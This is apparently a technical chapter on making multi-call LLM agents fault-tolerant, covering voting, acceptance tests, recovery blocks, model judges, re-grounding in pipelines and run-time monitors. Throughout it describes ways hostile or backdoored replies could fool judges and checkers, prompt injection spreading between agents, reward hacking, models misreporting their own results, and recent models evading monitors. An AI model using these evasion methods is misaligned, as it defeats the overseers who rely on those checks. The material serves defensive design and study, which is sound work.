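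Wolf and colleagues recovered most of the loss by filtering the replies before the final call. Their most effective method on the reading test turned each reply from the second group into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the replies into two clusters and dropped the smaller one. Accuracy on that test rose from 44% to 82%, and the mixture's performance on general questions recovered completely. They tested the filter against only one deceptive model. If two models made the same false argument, the filter would probably drop the honest reply, because it would be in the smaller cluster.

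When the example agent's orchestrator can compare the replicas' replies directly, as it can with package names, counting matching replies in ordinary code is therefore safer than using a final model call to merge them. If the task needs one merged text, a model can write it, but the orchestrator should treat the result as a single reply that may be bad.

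## Checking an answer with tests, proofs and other models

Unlike a vote, a check can catch a mistake that most of the replicas share. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, for example, 18 programs shared the circle error. A single test using a flat triangle whose longest side just fits across the permitted circle would have rejected all of them, if somebody had thought to write it.

Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) describe the reversal check, which works back from the output to the input. For example, a program can check the claimed factors of a large number by multiplying them. The method does not work if the output is only "yes, this number is prime", because that answer contains too little information to work back to the number.

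An agent designer can have the orchestrator ask for evidence it can check, rather than only a yes or no. For example, the orchestrator can ask for an input that makes a billing function return a negative total, then run the function on that input. If the model replies that it found no such input, the orchestrator can't check that reply this way.

The drawback is that somebody has to write each check. Avižienis notes that voting can use one general decision rule for every service, whereas each service needs its own acceptance test.

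### Recovery blocks

A recovery block combines a check with another attempt. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a paper that first appeared in 1975, wanted programs to survive design mistakes left in the software as well as occasional hardware faults. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes the steps:

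1. The program keeps what it needs to restore its current state.
2. It runs the first version of the code.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, the program continues and ignores the other versions.
5. If the result fails, or the version crashes or takes too long, the program restores the old state and runs the next version.
6. If no version passes, the whole block has failed. A larger block around it then restores an earlier state and tries its own alternative.

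In Melliar-Smith's example, a program sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, which takes less computation than checking that it contains the same numbers. If the input is 5, 1, 4, a faulty version that returns 3, 3, 4 passes. Few accidental errors would preserve the sum, but an attacker who knows the test can always choose wrong numbers that do.

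A good acceptance test also checks for changes that nobody requested. Melliar-Smith wanted it to confirm that the right values had changed and that nothing else had. For the example agent, the orchestrator could compare the list of changed files with the files the fix needs. A reply that repairs the billing code but also edits the login code would fail. Melliar-Smith expected a rigorous test to take about as much work as the calculation it checks, and thought an earlier suggestion of 10% was optimistic.

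In an agent, the state to restore after a failed attempt includes the prompt. A recovery block hides the failed attempt from the next version and records it only in a log. An ordinary agent loop leaves the failed code and the error messages in the prompt. Keeping them there helps a model correct an ordinary mistake, but it also passes a hostile reply on to the next attempt, and the error messages may reveal what the test checks. A reasonable middle course is to allow one retry with the error messages and, if that fails, restore both the files and the prompt and switch to a different model.

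Johnson points out that restoring the state is hard if the failed code has already had outside effects, for example on equipment it controls. In the example agent, the test therefore has to come before the push.

A fallback can also weaken the test. Shrivastava and Akinpelu observe in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that a shared test can demand no more than the weakest version is meant to deliver. For example, if the fallback for a broken discount is to switch the discount off, the shared test cannot require the right discount. They solve this by putting a stricter test inside the first version, which checks the full requirement before the shared test runs.

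### How many bad replies get through

Suppose 1% of replies are bad and the checker misses 20% of those. Then 0.2% of all replies are bad and get through. If the checker misses 60% of the bad replies because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them, the share rises to 0.6%.

The checker will also reject some good replies, and the orchestrator has to repeat those calls. Let *b* be the share of replies that are bad, *m* the share of bad replies the checker misses, and *r* the share of good replies it rejects. The probability that it accepts a reply is

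*A* = *bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*).

If the orchestrator repeats each call until a reply passes, it needs 1/*A* calls per step on average, and a fraction *bm*/*A* of the accepted replies is bad. The table applies this to a 40-step run, assuming independent attempts.

| Checker | Bad share of accepted replies | Average calls per run | Runs with a bad reply accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40 | 33% |
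| Misses 20%, rejects no good replies | 0.20% | 40.3 | 8% |
| Misses 20%, rejects 5% of good replies | 0.21% | 42.4 | 8% |
| Misses 60%, rejects 5% of good replies | 0.63% | 42.3 | 22% |

The false rejections add only about two calls per run. But with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false rejection rate, about six of every seven rejections are false alarms. A developer who reads the log may conclude that the checker is useless and switch it off.

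Repeating a call until a reply passes is dangerous if the test is wrong. A test with the wrong expected total rejects every correct program, so the first program to pass will be wrong. Repetition also helps an attacker. If each hostile reply has an independent 20% chance of passing, five attempts give a 67% chance that at least one does. The orchestrator therefore needs a limit on attempts, after which it fails closed.

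Having more versions in reserve barely affects how many errors go undetected. In Melliar-Smith's analysis, the approximate formula for undetected errors doesn't depend on the number of versions once there are at least two. The test's miss rate matters far more. Recovery blocks give no protection against a design mistake that affects both the test and every version.

Ghanem proposes measuring this dependence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the generating model's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. In the example, the ratio is 60% / 20% = 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker is independent of the model. The designer has to plant known flaws to measure the ratio, because a log of rejections doesn't include the flaws the checker missed. Randell and colleagues noted in 1978 that false alarms attract attention and get fixed quickly, while missed errors do not.

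### Checkers ranked by what they depend on

The table ranks checkers by how little they depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the reply. The order is approximate, because a reliable outside record can be better than a poor set of tests.

| Checker | What it catches | What it misses | How a hostile reply could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exact rule | Any violation of the stated property | Mistakes in the property, and harm it does not cover | By proving a weaker property, or doing harm the rule allows |
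| Program tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs | By behaving well only on the tested inputs, or changing the tests |
| Comparison with outside data | Invented or outdated facts | Errors in the data | By relying on data the attacker has planted |
| A different model | Mistakes the second model does not share | Mistakes both models make | By including text that persuades the second model |
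| The same model | Chance slips | Its habitual mistakes | By including persuasive text, or a trigger for a backdoor |

A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so the author need not be trusted. The weak point is the statement being proved. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The proof relies on that specification being right and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, a hostile reply can contain a valid proof of something trivial. The orchestrator should therefore supply the statement and reject any assumptions the reply adds.

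Even a crude rule can catch a mistake that a strong model overlooks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rule that halts the analysis when more than 5% of answers are empty would have exposed the problem. Newer models also need checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

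Tests are weaker when the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, because, as Ghanem points out, both then rest on the same assumptions about what the program should do. If the shop subtracts discounts before adding tax, but the model writes both the program and the tests to subtract them afterwards, every test will pass. A hostile reply can also include tests that check nothing. Somebody else should write the tests from the specification, and the orchestrator should keep them where the coding calls cannot change them.

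A checker should also examine the code itself instead of the model's description of it. In the tentative forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model misstated numbers in its own code, which at first made correct alarms look false.

Outside data can be wrong or incomplete. Randell and colleagues give the example of a stock-control program that cannot detect valid but incorrect data, so its records may not match the actual stock. A package registry can confirm that a package exists but not that it is safe. An attacker could register a package under a name that models tend to invent.

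Melliar-Smith compares the assumptions behind testing, proof and recovery blocks. Testing relies on the test cases being sufficient, proof on the programming language and computer behaving as specified, and recovery blocks on the versions and the acceptance test failing independently. Using all three reduces the dependence on any one of these assumptions, but all three also rely on a correct specification, so someone who knows what the shop needs should review it.

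### Models as judges

Some replies, such as an explanation of how the billing code works, cannot be checked with a test or exact rule, so the orchestrator may ask another model to judge them. Many studies have found that models favour their own writing. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answer may in fact be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own family by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. Judges from four families of open-weight models made 9,312 judgements, each a choice between answers from two families. Yi answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three. All four judges favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. No judge saw its own answers, so judging answers with a different model from the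 same family does not remove the bias.

Familiar wording may partly explain why the judges prefer text from related models. On average, they gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave to other models' text. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions another possibility, that a model treats a certain style as good and therefore both writes in it and rewards it.

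The order of the answers was a bigger problem than model family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. An orchestrator that compares two replies should have them judged in both orders and treat a reversal as no decision. The judges in this study were fairly small, older models, so newer ones may be more consistent.

Other studies mostly point the same way on self-preference:

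- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even without knowing who had written it. Outside judges hardly ever put Qwen's answers first, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the others did.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, compared judges with human ratings and with six unrelated models. Most judges gave extra support to their own model or a related one.
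- Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study in which models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models for bias toward their own answers. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

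The main counter-evidence is *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test in which strong models judged replies from their own and other model families. They showed no strong tendency to fail their own family's replies less often. The bias seems to depend on the task and the models, so a designer should measure it on the kind of reply the agent will produce. Most of these studies also asked judges to compare or rank answers, so their figures do not directly give the miss rate of a checker that accepts or rejects one reply.

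### Text that influences the judge

A false label alone can change a judge's score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. Because no model had written the constraints, the judges could not recognize a style. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections. Scores rose when a label attributed a selection to the judge itself and fell when it named another model, regardless of who had made the selection.

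The medical judges still favoured their own answers when the answers were unlabelled. Both results make sense if familiar wording and stated authorship each affect a judge's choice. An attacker could exploit the effect of stated authorship by adding a statement to a hostile reply that the judge's own model wrote it. The orchestrator should remove such statements and any other information about the author.

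Edits that do not affect the code's behaviour can also change the verdict. Ghanem cites a study in which GPT-4, a much older model, judged whether code was vulnerable. Trivial renaming reversed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions reversed it in about one in four. A hostile reply can also contain text aimed at the judge, such as a comment saying that a security team has approved the code. Removing comments before the judge reads the code eliminates the easiest place for such text, but it can still appear in names and quoted strings.

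A router that inserted a hostile package could also change the judge's "reject" to "accept". If the orchestrator must use routers, it should send the judge's call through a different router. The judge should have no tools, and the orchestrator should allow it to return only a fixed verdict, such as "accept" or "reject".

### Agent teams that check less

Adding agents to a system can result in less checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Anthropic model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder.

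The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which no program could do. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the 95% goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers could then measure which goal the agents sacrificed.

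With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but one to five points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave on another.

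Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs to find out what went wrong. The teams ran the complete program on real data less often than the single agent did, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they discovered one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team. A statistical adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to four points. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

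Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The experiments covered separate reviewers, coders reviewing each other and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable.

The best remedy combined a safety lead with a written specification. The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught rose by an average of 26 points with the lead alone, 15 with the specification alone, and 32 with both. The combination was the most reliable across both programming tasks, while each measure alone worked well with some models and poorly with others. The specification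 hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably helped by making their individual decisions more cautious.

The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and no agent was hostile. A hostile safety lead could change any file and then report that the program was safe, so the orchestrator should run the complete tests itself, as a fixed step, instead of relying on an agent to decide to run them. In the example agent, the orchestrator runs them after the last edit and before the push, even if an earlier call has reported that all the tests pass.

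## Arranging the steps so that later ones can recover

Some bad replies will pass every check, and the damage they do then depends on what later calls can read. A later call given only the bad reply will probably build on it, but one that is also given the original problem may still reach the right answer.

### How one bad reply spreads

Many agent systems pass work along a chain, for example from a researcher to an analyst to a writer. According to *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each call usually receives only the previous call's text, with no record of where its claims came from. Rewriting can also remove signs of trouble, so a figure that the researcher introduced with "one website claims" may reach the writer as a plain fact.

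In an ordinary agent loop, the error stays in the prompt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this. Let *q̄* be the probability that a call goes wrong when everything before it is right, and let *c* be the strength of the effect that earlier errors have on later calls. Call *t* then goes wrong with probability of about

*qₜ* = *q̄* + *c*(*q*₁ + … + *qₜ*₋₁) = *q̄*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

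With *q̄* = 1% and an invented *c* of 0.05, the example agent's first call has a 1% chance of going wrong and its fortieth has a 6.7% chance. The average number of bad calls per run is 1.2, compared with 0.4 if *c* were zero. The paper does not estimate *c* from data, so the formula shows how errors could compound but does not predict how fast they would.

Planted text can also pass through several steps before it does harm. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) examined 479 attacks on Claude Code and Codex. In 87% of them, at least three steps took in, passed on or acted on the planted text, often through files, memory or the work of sub-agents.

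A filter on user input and web pages does not inspect the messages that agents send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through such messages succeeded 31% of the time in a test system of six agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an agent with many permissions may accept a forged message from a compromised agent with few, and carry out an action that the sender could not. In the experiments of *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), reviewers further down the chain rarely restored a correct answer once an injection had succeeded.

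### Chains, supervisors and connected groups

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a group faulty and measured how much worse the group performed. They tested two existing systems for each of three arrangements, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

| Arrangement | How messages travel | Average loss of performance |
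|---|---|---|
| Chain | One way, from each agent to the next | 23.7% |
| Fully connected group | Both ways between all agents | 10.5% |
| Tree with a supervisor | From the supervisor to the workers, and both ways between workers | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage to the supervisor, which received several agents' answers to the same question and could reject a bad one. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent wrote a second version. The comparison therefore partly measures the effect of duplicated work rather than of how the agents were arranged.

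A supervisor also protects the group only from faulty workers, because the agent that hands out the work can mislead everyone below it. In one of the chains, the programming score fell to 22.0 when the product manager was faulty, compared with 26.8 when the coder was.

If the workers do different parts of a task, the supervisor has no duplicate answers to compare. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) argues that the supervisor then helps only to the extent that it can detect and suppress inconsistencies between the parts. If eight workers each independently get their part wrong 1% of the time, at least one part is wrong in 7.7% of runs. A supervisor that catches and corrects half of the errors reduces this to 3.9%, but one that only joins the parts leaves it at 7.7%.

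*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Huang's ranking. The researchers dropped, delayed, cut short or altered messages between agents working on 100 web, office and programming tasks. The "flat" system still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy.

Much of the disagreement comes from the labels "hierarchy" and "flat". Zhou's hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. The flat system was a chain with one extra path, rather than a fully connected group, and that path carried the worker's evidence straight to the final decision. The extra path raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when a fault destroyed the evidence on the main path, but changed it by less than one point when the fault came before the paths divided.

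Both studies suggest that a system recovers when later steps can get the information they need by a route that avoids the fault. More connections make such a route more likely, which fits the finding in *ResMAS* (2026) that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. But each added link also lets a hostile reply reach another agent.

The second route must go back to the source. Zhou and colleagues found that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence only repeated the error, whereas fetching the evidence again could correct it. In one test on a chain, checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when the same fault also affected the replacement. If call 7 of the example agent misdescribes a billing function, a later call should reopen the file instead of asking for a better summary of what call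 7 wrote.

### Showing later steps the problem again

Often the easiest way to give a later step an independent route to the answer is to give it the original problem again, alongside the previous step's output. This is called re-grounding. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps after an early mistake in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*.

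Their chain solved arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extracted the facts, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. Each stage normally received only the previous stage's output. The researchers added a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output, and showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. They tested four small open models, with extended reasoning switched off, on the same 120 problems throughout. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

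| Model | One direct call, no fault | Chain, no fault | Chain with the fault | Fault, next stage re-grounded | Fault, all three re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 25.8 | 36.7 |

Re-grounding also improves some chains that have no fault, so Bu and colleagues divided each chain's accuracy with the fault by its accuracy without it. On Qwen3-14B, this ratio rose from 0.368 with no re-grounding to 0.692 with all three stages re-grounded. It rose even more on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Llama solved too few problems without the fault for the experiment to detect the fault's effect.

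Most of the gain came from re-grounding the stage right after the fault. On Qwen3-14B, this added about 60 tokens per problem to a chain that used about 918, and raised the retained share to 0.762. Re-grounding a second stage helped the faulty chain solve eight more problems, but the retained share fell to 0.692, only because accuracy without the fault rose more than accuracy with it. Re-grounding the third stage added nothing.

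A longer prompt does not explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced every word of the repeated problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B retained only 22.1% of the accuracy that the fully re-grounded chain achieved without a fault. It retained 43.3% with half the words visible and 69.2% with all of them visible. The blanked prompts were about as long as the full ones, and slightly longer on Phi-4.

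A re-grounded stage may simply be solving the problem again. On Phi-4, the fully re-grounded chain solved 58.3% of problems when the stages could read the faulty message and 79.2% when one uninformative line replaced it, so the message was worse than none. The same replacement made no measurable difference on the two Qwen models.

Later stages need the problem statement as well as the full history. Bu and colleagues gave every stage all the earlier stages' outputs, but not the problem statement. Without a fault, this raised the share of problems Qwen3-14B solved from 56.7% to 78.3%. With the fault, it still solved only about 22%, because the history contained the false step. Adding the problem statement to the history raised this to 60%.

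An ordinary agent loop is closest to that last arrangement, since the prompt keeps the user's request at the top, followed by everything that came after it. The loop loses this advantage when a summary replaces the older history or when the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent. In both cases, the orchestrator should insert the request word for word from a stored copy.

An inspector, an extra call that reviews and corrects the work, also needs to see the problem. With the fault present, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher in chains whose inspector could see the problem than in chains whose inspector could not. On both Qwen models, an inspector that could not see the problem changed no results. When there was no fault, adding such an inspector reduced Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3%. Huang and colleagues had earlier recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty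 agent by adding an inspector and telling agents to challenge each other. Bu and colleagues point out that this inspector received the chat history, which included the task.

Re-grounding cannot help after the last step. When Bu and colleagues put the same fault into the fourth stage of the ordinary chain, Qwen3-14B solved only 1.7% of problems. Re-grounding also works less well on some tasks. On a task about following moves around a grid, the fully re-grounded Qwen3-14B chain retained only 22.5% of its accuracy. The fault was harmless and set in advance, and the paper states that its results do not cover an adversary who chooses the fault.

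### What gets lost between steps

A chain can lose information even when every reply is accurate. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Decomposition Tax* by running 21 open models, with no injected faults, both with and without the original problem repeated at each stage (re-grounding). In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of competition mathematics problems without re-grounding and 55.5% with it, while a single call solved 79.5%. A newer model, gemma-4-12B, still lost 37 points without re-grounding.

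The losses were largest where one stage had to condense the problem into a list of quantities. A list such as "two discounts, 10% and 5%" leaves out whether the second discount applies to the full price or to the reduced one. Telling the stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut gemma-3-12B's loss in one chain from 36.5 points to 7.0.

If only one stage can be given the problem again, it should be the one after the lossy step. On all seven models tested, this worked better than giving the problem again to the stage before the lossy step. On the competition problems, giving it again to the earlier stage was slightly worse than not giving it again at all. Everything after the earlier stage depends on it, but any extra detail it passes on can still disappear at the lossy step.

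### When splitting a task is worth it

The first two columns of the results table show that, even without a fault, the four-stage chain was less accurate than a single direct call on three of the four models, by 12.5 to 31.7 percentage points. On Phi-4 it was slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A three-stage version was about as accurate as the single call. For problems that fit in one prompt, splitting the work added places where a fault could enter without clearly improving accuracy.

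Agents that use tools need several calls, but that is not a reason to divide the work among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using the same tools and a matched computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. One task in the game needed only a recipe lookup and two more actions, yet a team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory.

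Teams also did 2% to 15% worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, although each configuration attempted only 20 of them. Across the benchmarks, extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that threshold still holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models get stronger.

The same study reports that teams whose agents work without coordination amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong results. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

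Splitting can still be worthwhile when it makes a step easy to check. In the million-move puzzle run, for example, every prompt included the rules and the strategy, so each step was small but still had the information it needed. Splitting can also improve security. Having a quarantined model without tools read web pages may lower accuracy, but it limits what a hostile page can do. The example agent's bug fix is mostly sequential, so one loop should do the coding, with separate calls only where they remove permissions or provide an independent check.

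### When the original text is hostile

Re-grounding assumes that the original text is sound and that the fault arose later. If the text itself contains the attack, showing it again gives the attack another chance to succeed. Suppose each call that reads a hostile sentence has an independent 5% chance of obeying it. The chance that at least one call obeys is 5% if only the first of four calls reads the sentence, but 18.5% if all four do.

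Context minimization, one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare, does the opposite of re-grounding because it removes the user's text before the last call. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to trick it into a large discount. Re-grounding the call that writes the reply would give the model that text again.

The choice should therefore depend on who could have written the text. If the fault assumption is that the text's author and storage are sound, the orchestrator should show the text again to the step after a lossy or doubtful one. If a stranger could have written it, the orchestrator should keep it away from every call that chooses actions. It can send the text to a second quarantined call, have ordinary code compare that call's short answer with the first one's, and stop if they differ. This can catch a chance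 error in the first reading, but not a hostile page that misleads both calls.

A single request can contain both trusted and untrusted text. A developer might write "fix the bug this customer describes" and paste the customer's email underneath. If the interface stores the two separately, the orchestrator can repeat the developer's sentence to later calls and leave out the email. Asking a model to separate them would let the email influence how they are split. If the orchestrator cannot identify the developer's words, it should treat the whole request as untrusted.

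For the example agent, whose fault assumption treats the project's files as sound but not web pages, the rule gives these prompts:

| Step | Show again | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that write the fix | The developer's own request and the current source files | Web pages, and earlier descriptions of the files |
| Call 18, which picks the package | What the package must do, and the approved list | The full text of pages that recommend packages |
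| First call after a summary replaces the history | The developer's request, word for word | The summary's version of the request |
| Review before the push | The request, the exact changed lines and the test results | The coding calls' explanations and the rest of the history |

The reviewing call is the last model call before the push, so no later call can correct its mistakes. The orchestrator should let it block the push but not edit the code. A bad reply can then delay a sound fix or let through an existing flaw, but it cannot add a new one.

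## Watching calls at run time and recovering after an alarm

A coding agent that opens a file of passwords while fixing a discount has probably gone wrong, even if every reply so far has passed its tests. When a monitor raises an alarm about this, the orchestrator needs a planned way to return to a sound state.

### What a monitor can observe

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. The table lists five kinds of evidence a monitor can use. Visible reasoning is the text that many models write while working towards an answer.

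| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | False statements and odd requests | A hostile reply can contain reassuring text |
| Tool calls | What the agent is about to do | A harmful push can look like any other push |
| Visible reasoning | A harmful plan before any action | The text may leave out what mattered |
| Internal activity | Signs that never reach the text | Only someone who runs the model can read it |
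| Disagreement between replicas | A chance error, or one altered route | Nothing shows when all replicas fail together |

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal appears in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word, when the model reward hacks. The company built probes, small detectors that read these numbers, to catch reward hacking in real time.

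In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an LLM's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must carry information about them. But the training does not directly reward accuracy, so a fluent description can still be wrong.

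Where replicas already vote, the system can monitor disagreement without extra model calls. One lost vote means little, but the log can show a pattern. If the voter overrules two routers in about 10 of 1,000 runs each and a third router in 60, the third deserves investigation.

### Placing the monitor

The monitor should read each reply after it has passed the last party that could alter it and before the tool runs. A monitor at the provider would approve the genuine reply and miss a package name that the router swaps afterwards. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) records traffic at a gateway between the agent and the model, and the gateway copies every request and reply to a separate program. Neither the agent nor the attacker controlled that gateway, so neither could edit the record, but a hostile router in the same position could edit all of it. The example agent should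 therefore record traffic at the orchestrator's end of the connection and store the log on another machine.

A blocking monitor holds an action until it has a verdict, while a reporting monitor lets the run continue and raises any alarm later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a blocking monitor. File reads and project edits skip it, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow a harmful action, and removes tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. Putting both back made the monitor less accurate.

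The default rules forbid pushing straight to the main branch, so they would stop call 39, but they allow a push to the session's own working branch. The monitor also checks any task the agent hands to a sub-agent. Without that check, the sub-agent's monitor would treat the task as the user's own request.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting monitor in which the model that wrote a reply assesses the conversation immediately afterwards. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false alarms. These figures measure agreement with another classifier about misuse by users, so they don't show how often the monitor would catch a bad model call. A model with a backdoor could also give itself a good report. Reporting monitors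 act too late to stop a push, but they are useful for finding patterns across many runs, and this one has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one call in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 90% of bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If *b* is the share of calls that are bad, *d* the share of bad calls the monitor catches and *f* the share of good calls it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

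*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%.

Good calls outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so most alarms are false. Catching every bad call would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 runs of the example agent, assuming a person spends five minutes on each alarm. If the orchestrator pushes without a model call, the monitor can examine the changed lines at that point instead of call 39.

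| | All 40 calls | Calls 18 and 39 only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls watched | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad calls among them | 40 | 2 |
| Bad calls caught | 36 | About 2 |
| False alarms | About 400 | About 20 |
| Runs with at least one alarm | 35% | 2% |
| Review time | 36 hours | Under 2 hours |

Watching only the two risky calls reduces the monitoring work by a factor of 20, but still only 8% of alarms are real. It also leaves 38 of the 40 bad calls unwatched, which is acceptable only if tool limits and later checks contain the damage those calls can do. If an attacker aimed all 40 alterations at the two risky calls, the monitor would raise 36 real alarms and about 20 false ones, assuming it still caught 90% of the alterations, though a careful attacker would try to lower that rate.

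Claude Code's monitor reduces false alarms by checking calls in two stages. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A slower stage reconsidered only the flagged calls and cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 were bad, about 1% of the filter's alarms would be real, compared with 17% after both stages. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured this on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed, so the true miss rate after both stages could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%.

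### How reliable monitors are in late 2026

Monitors remain useful, but the evidence they rely on is getting poorer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some weakened faster than they had expected. In AISI's tests, recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile but has found no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

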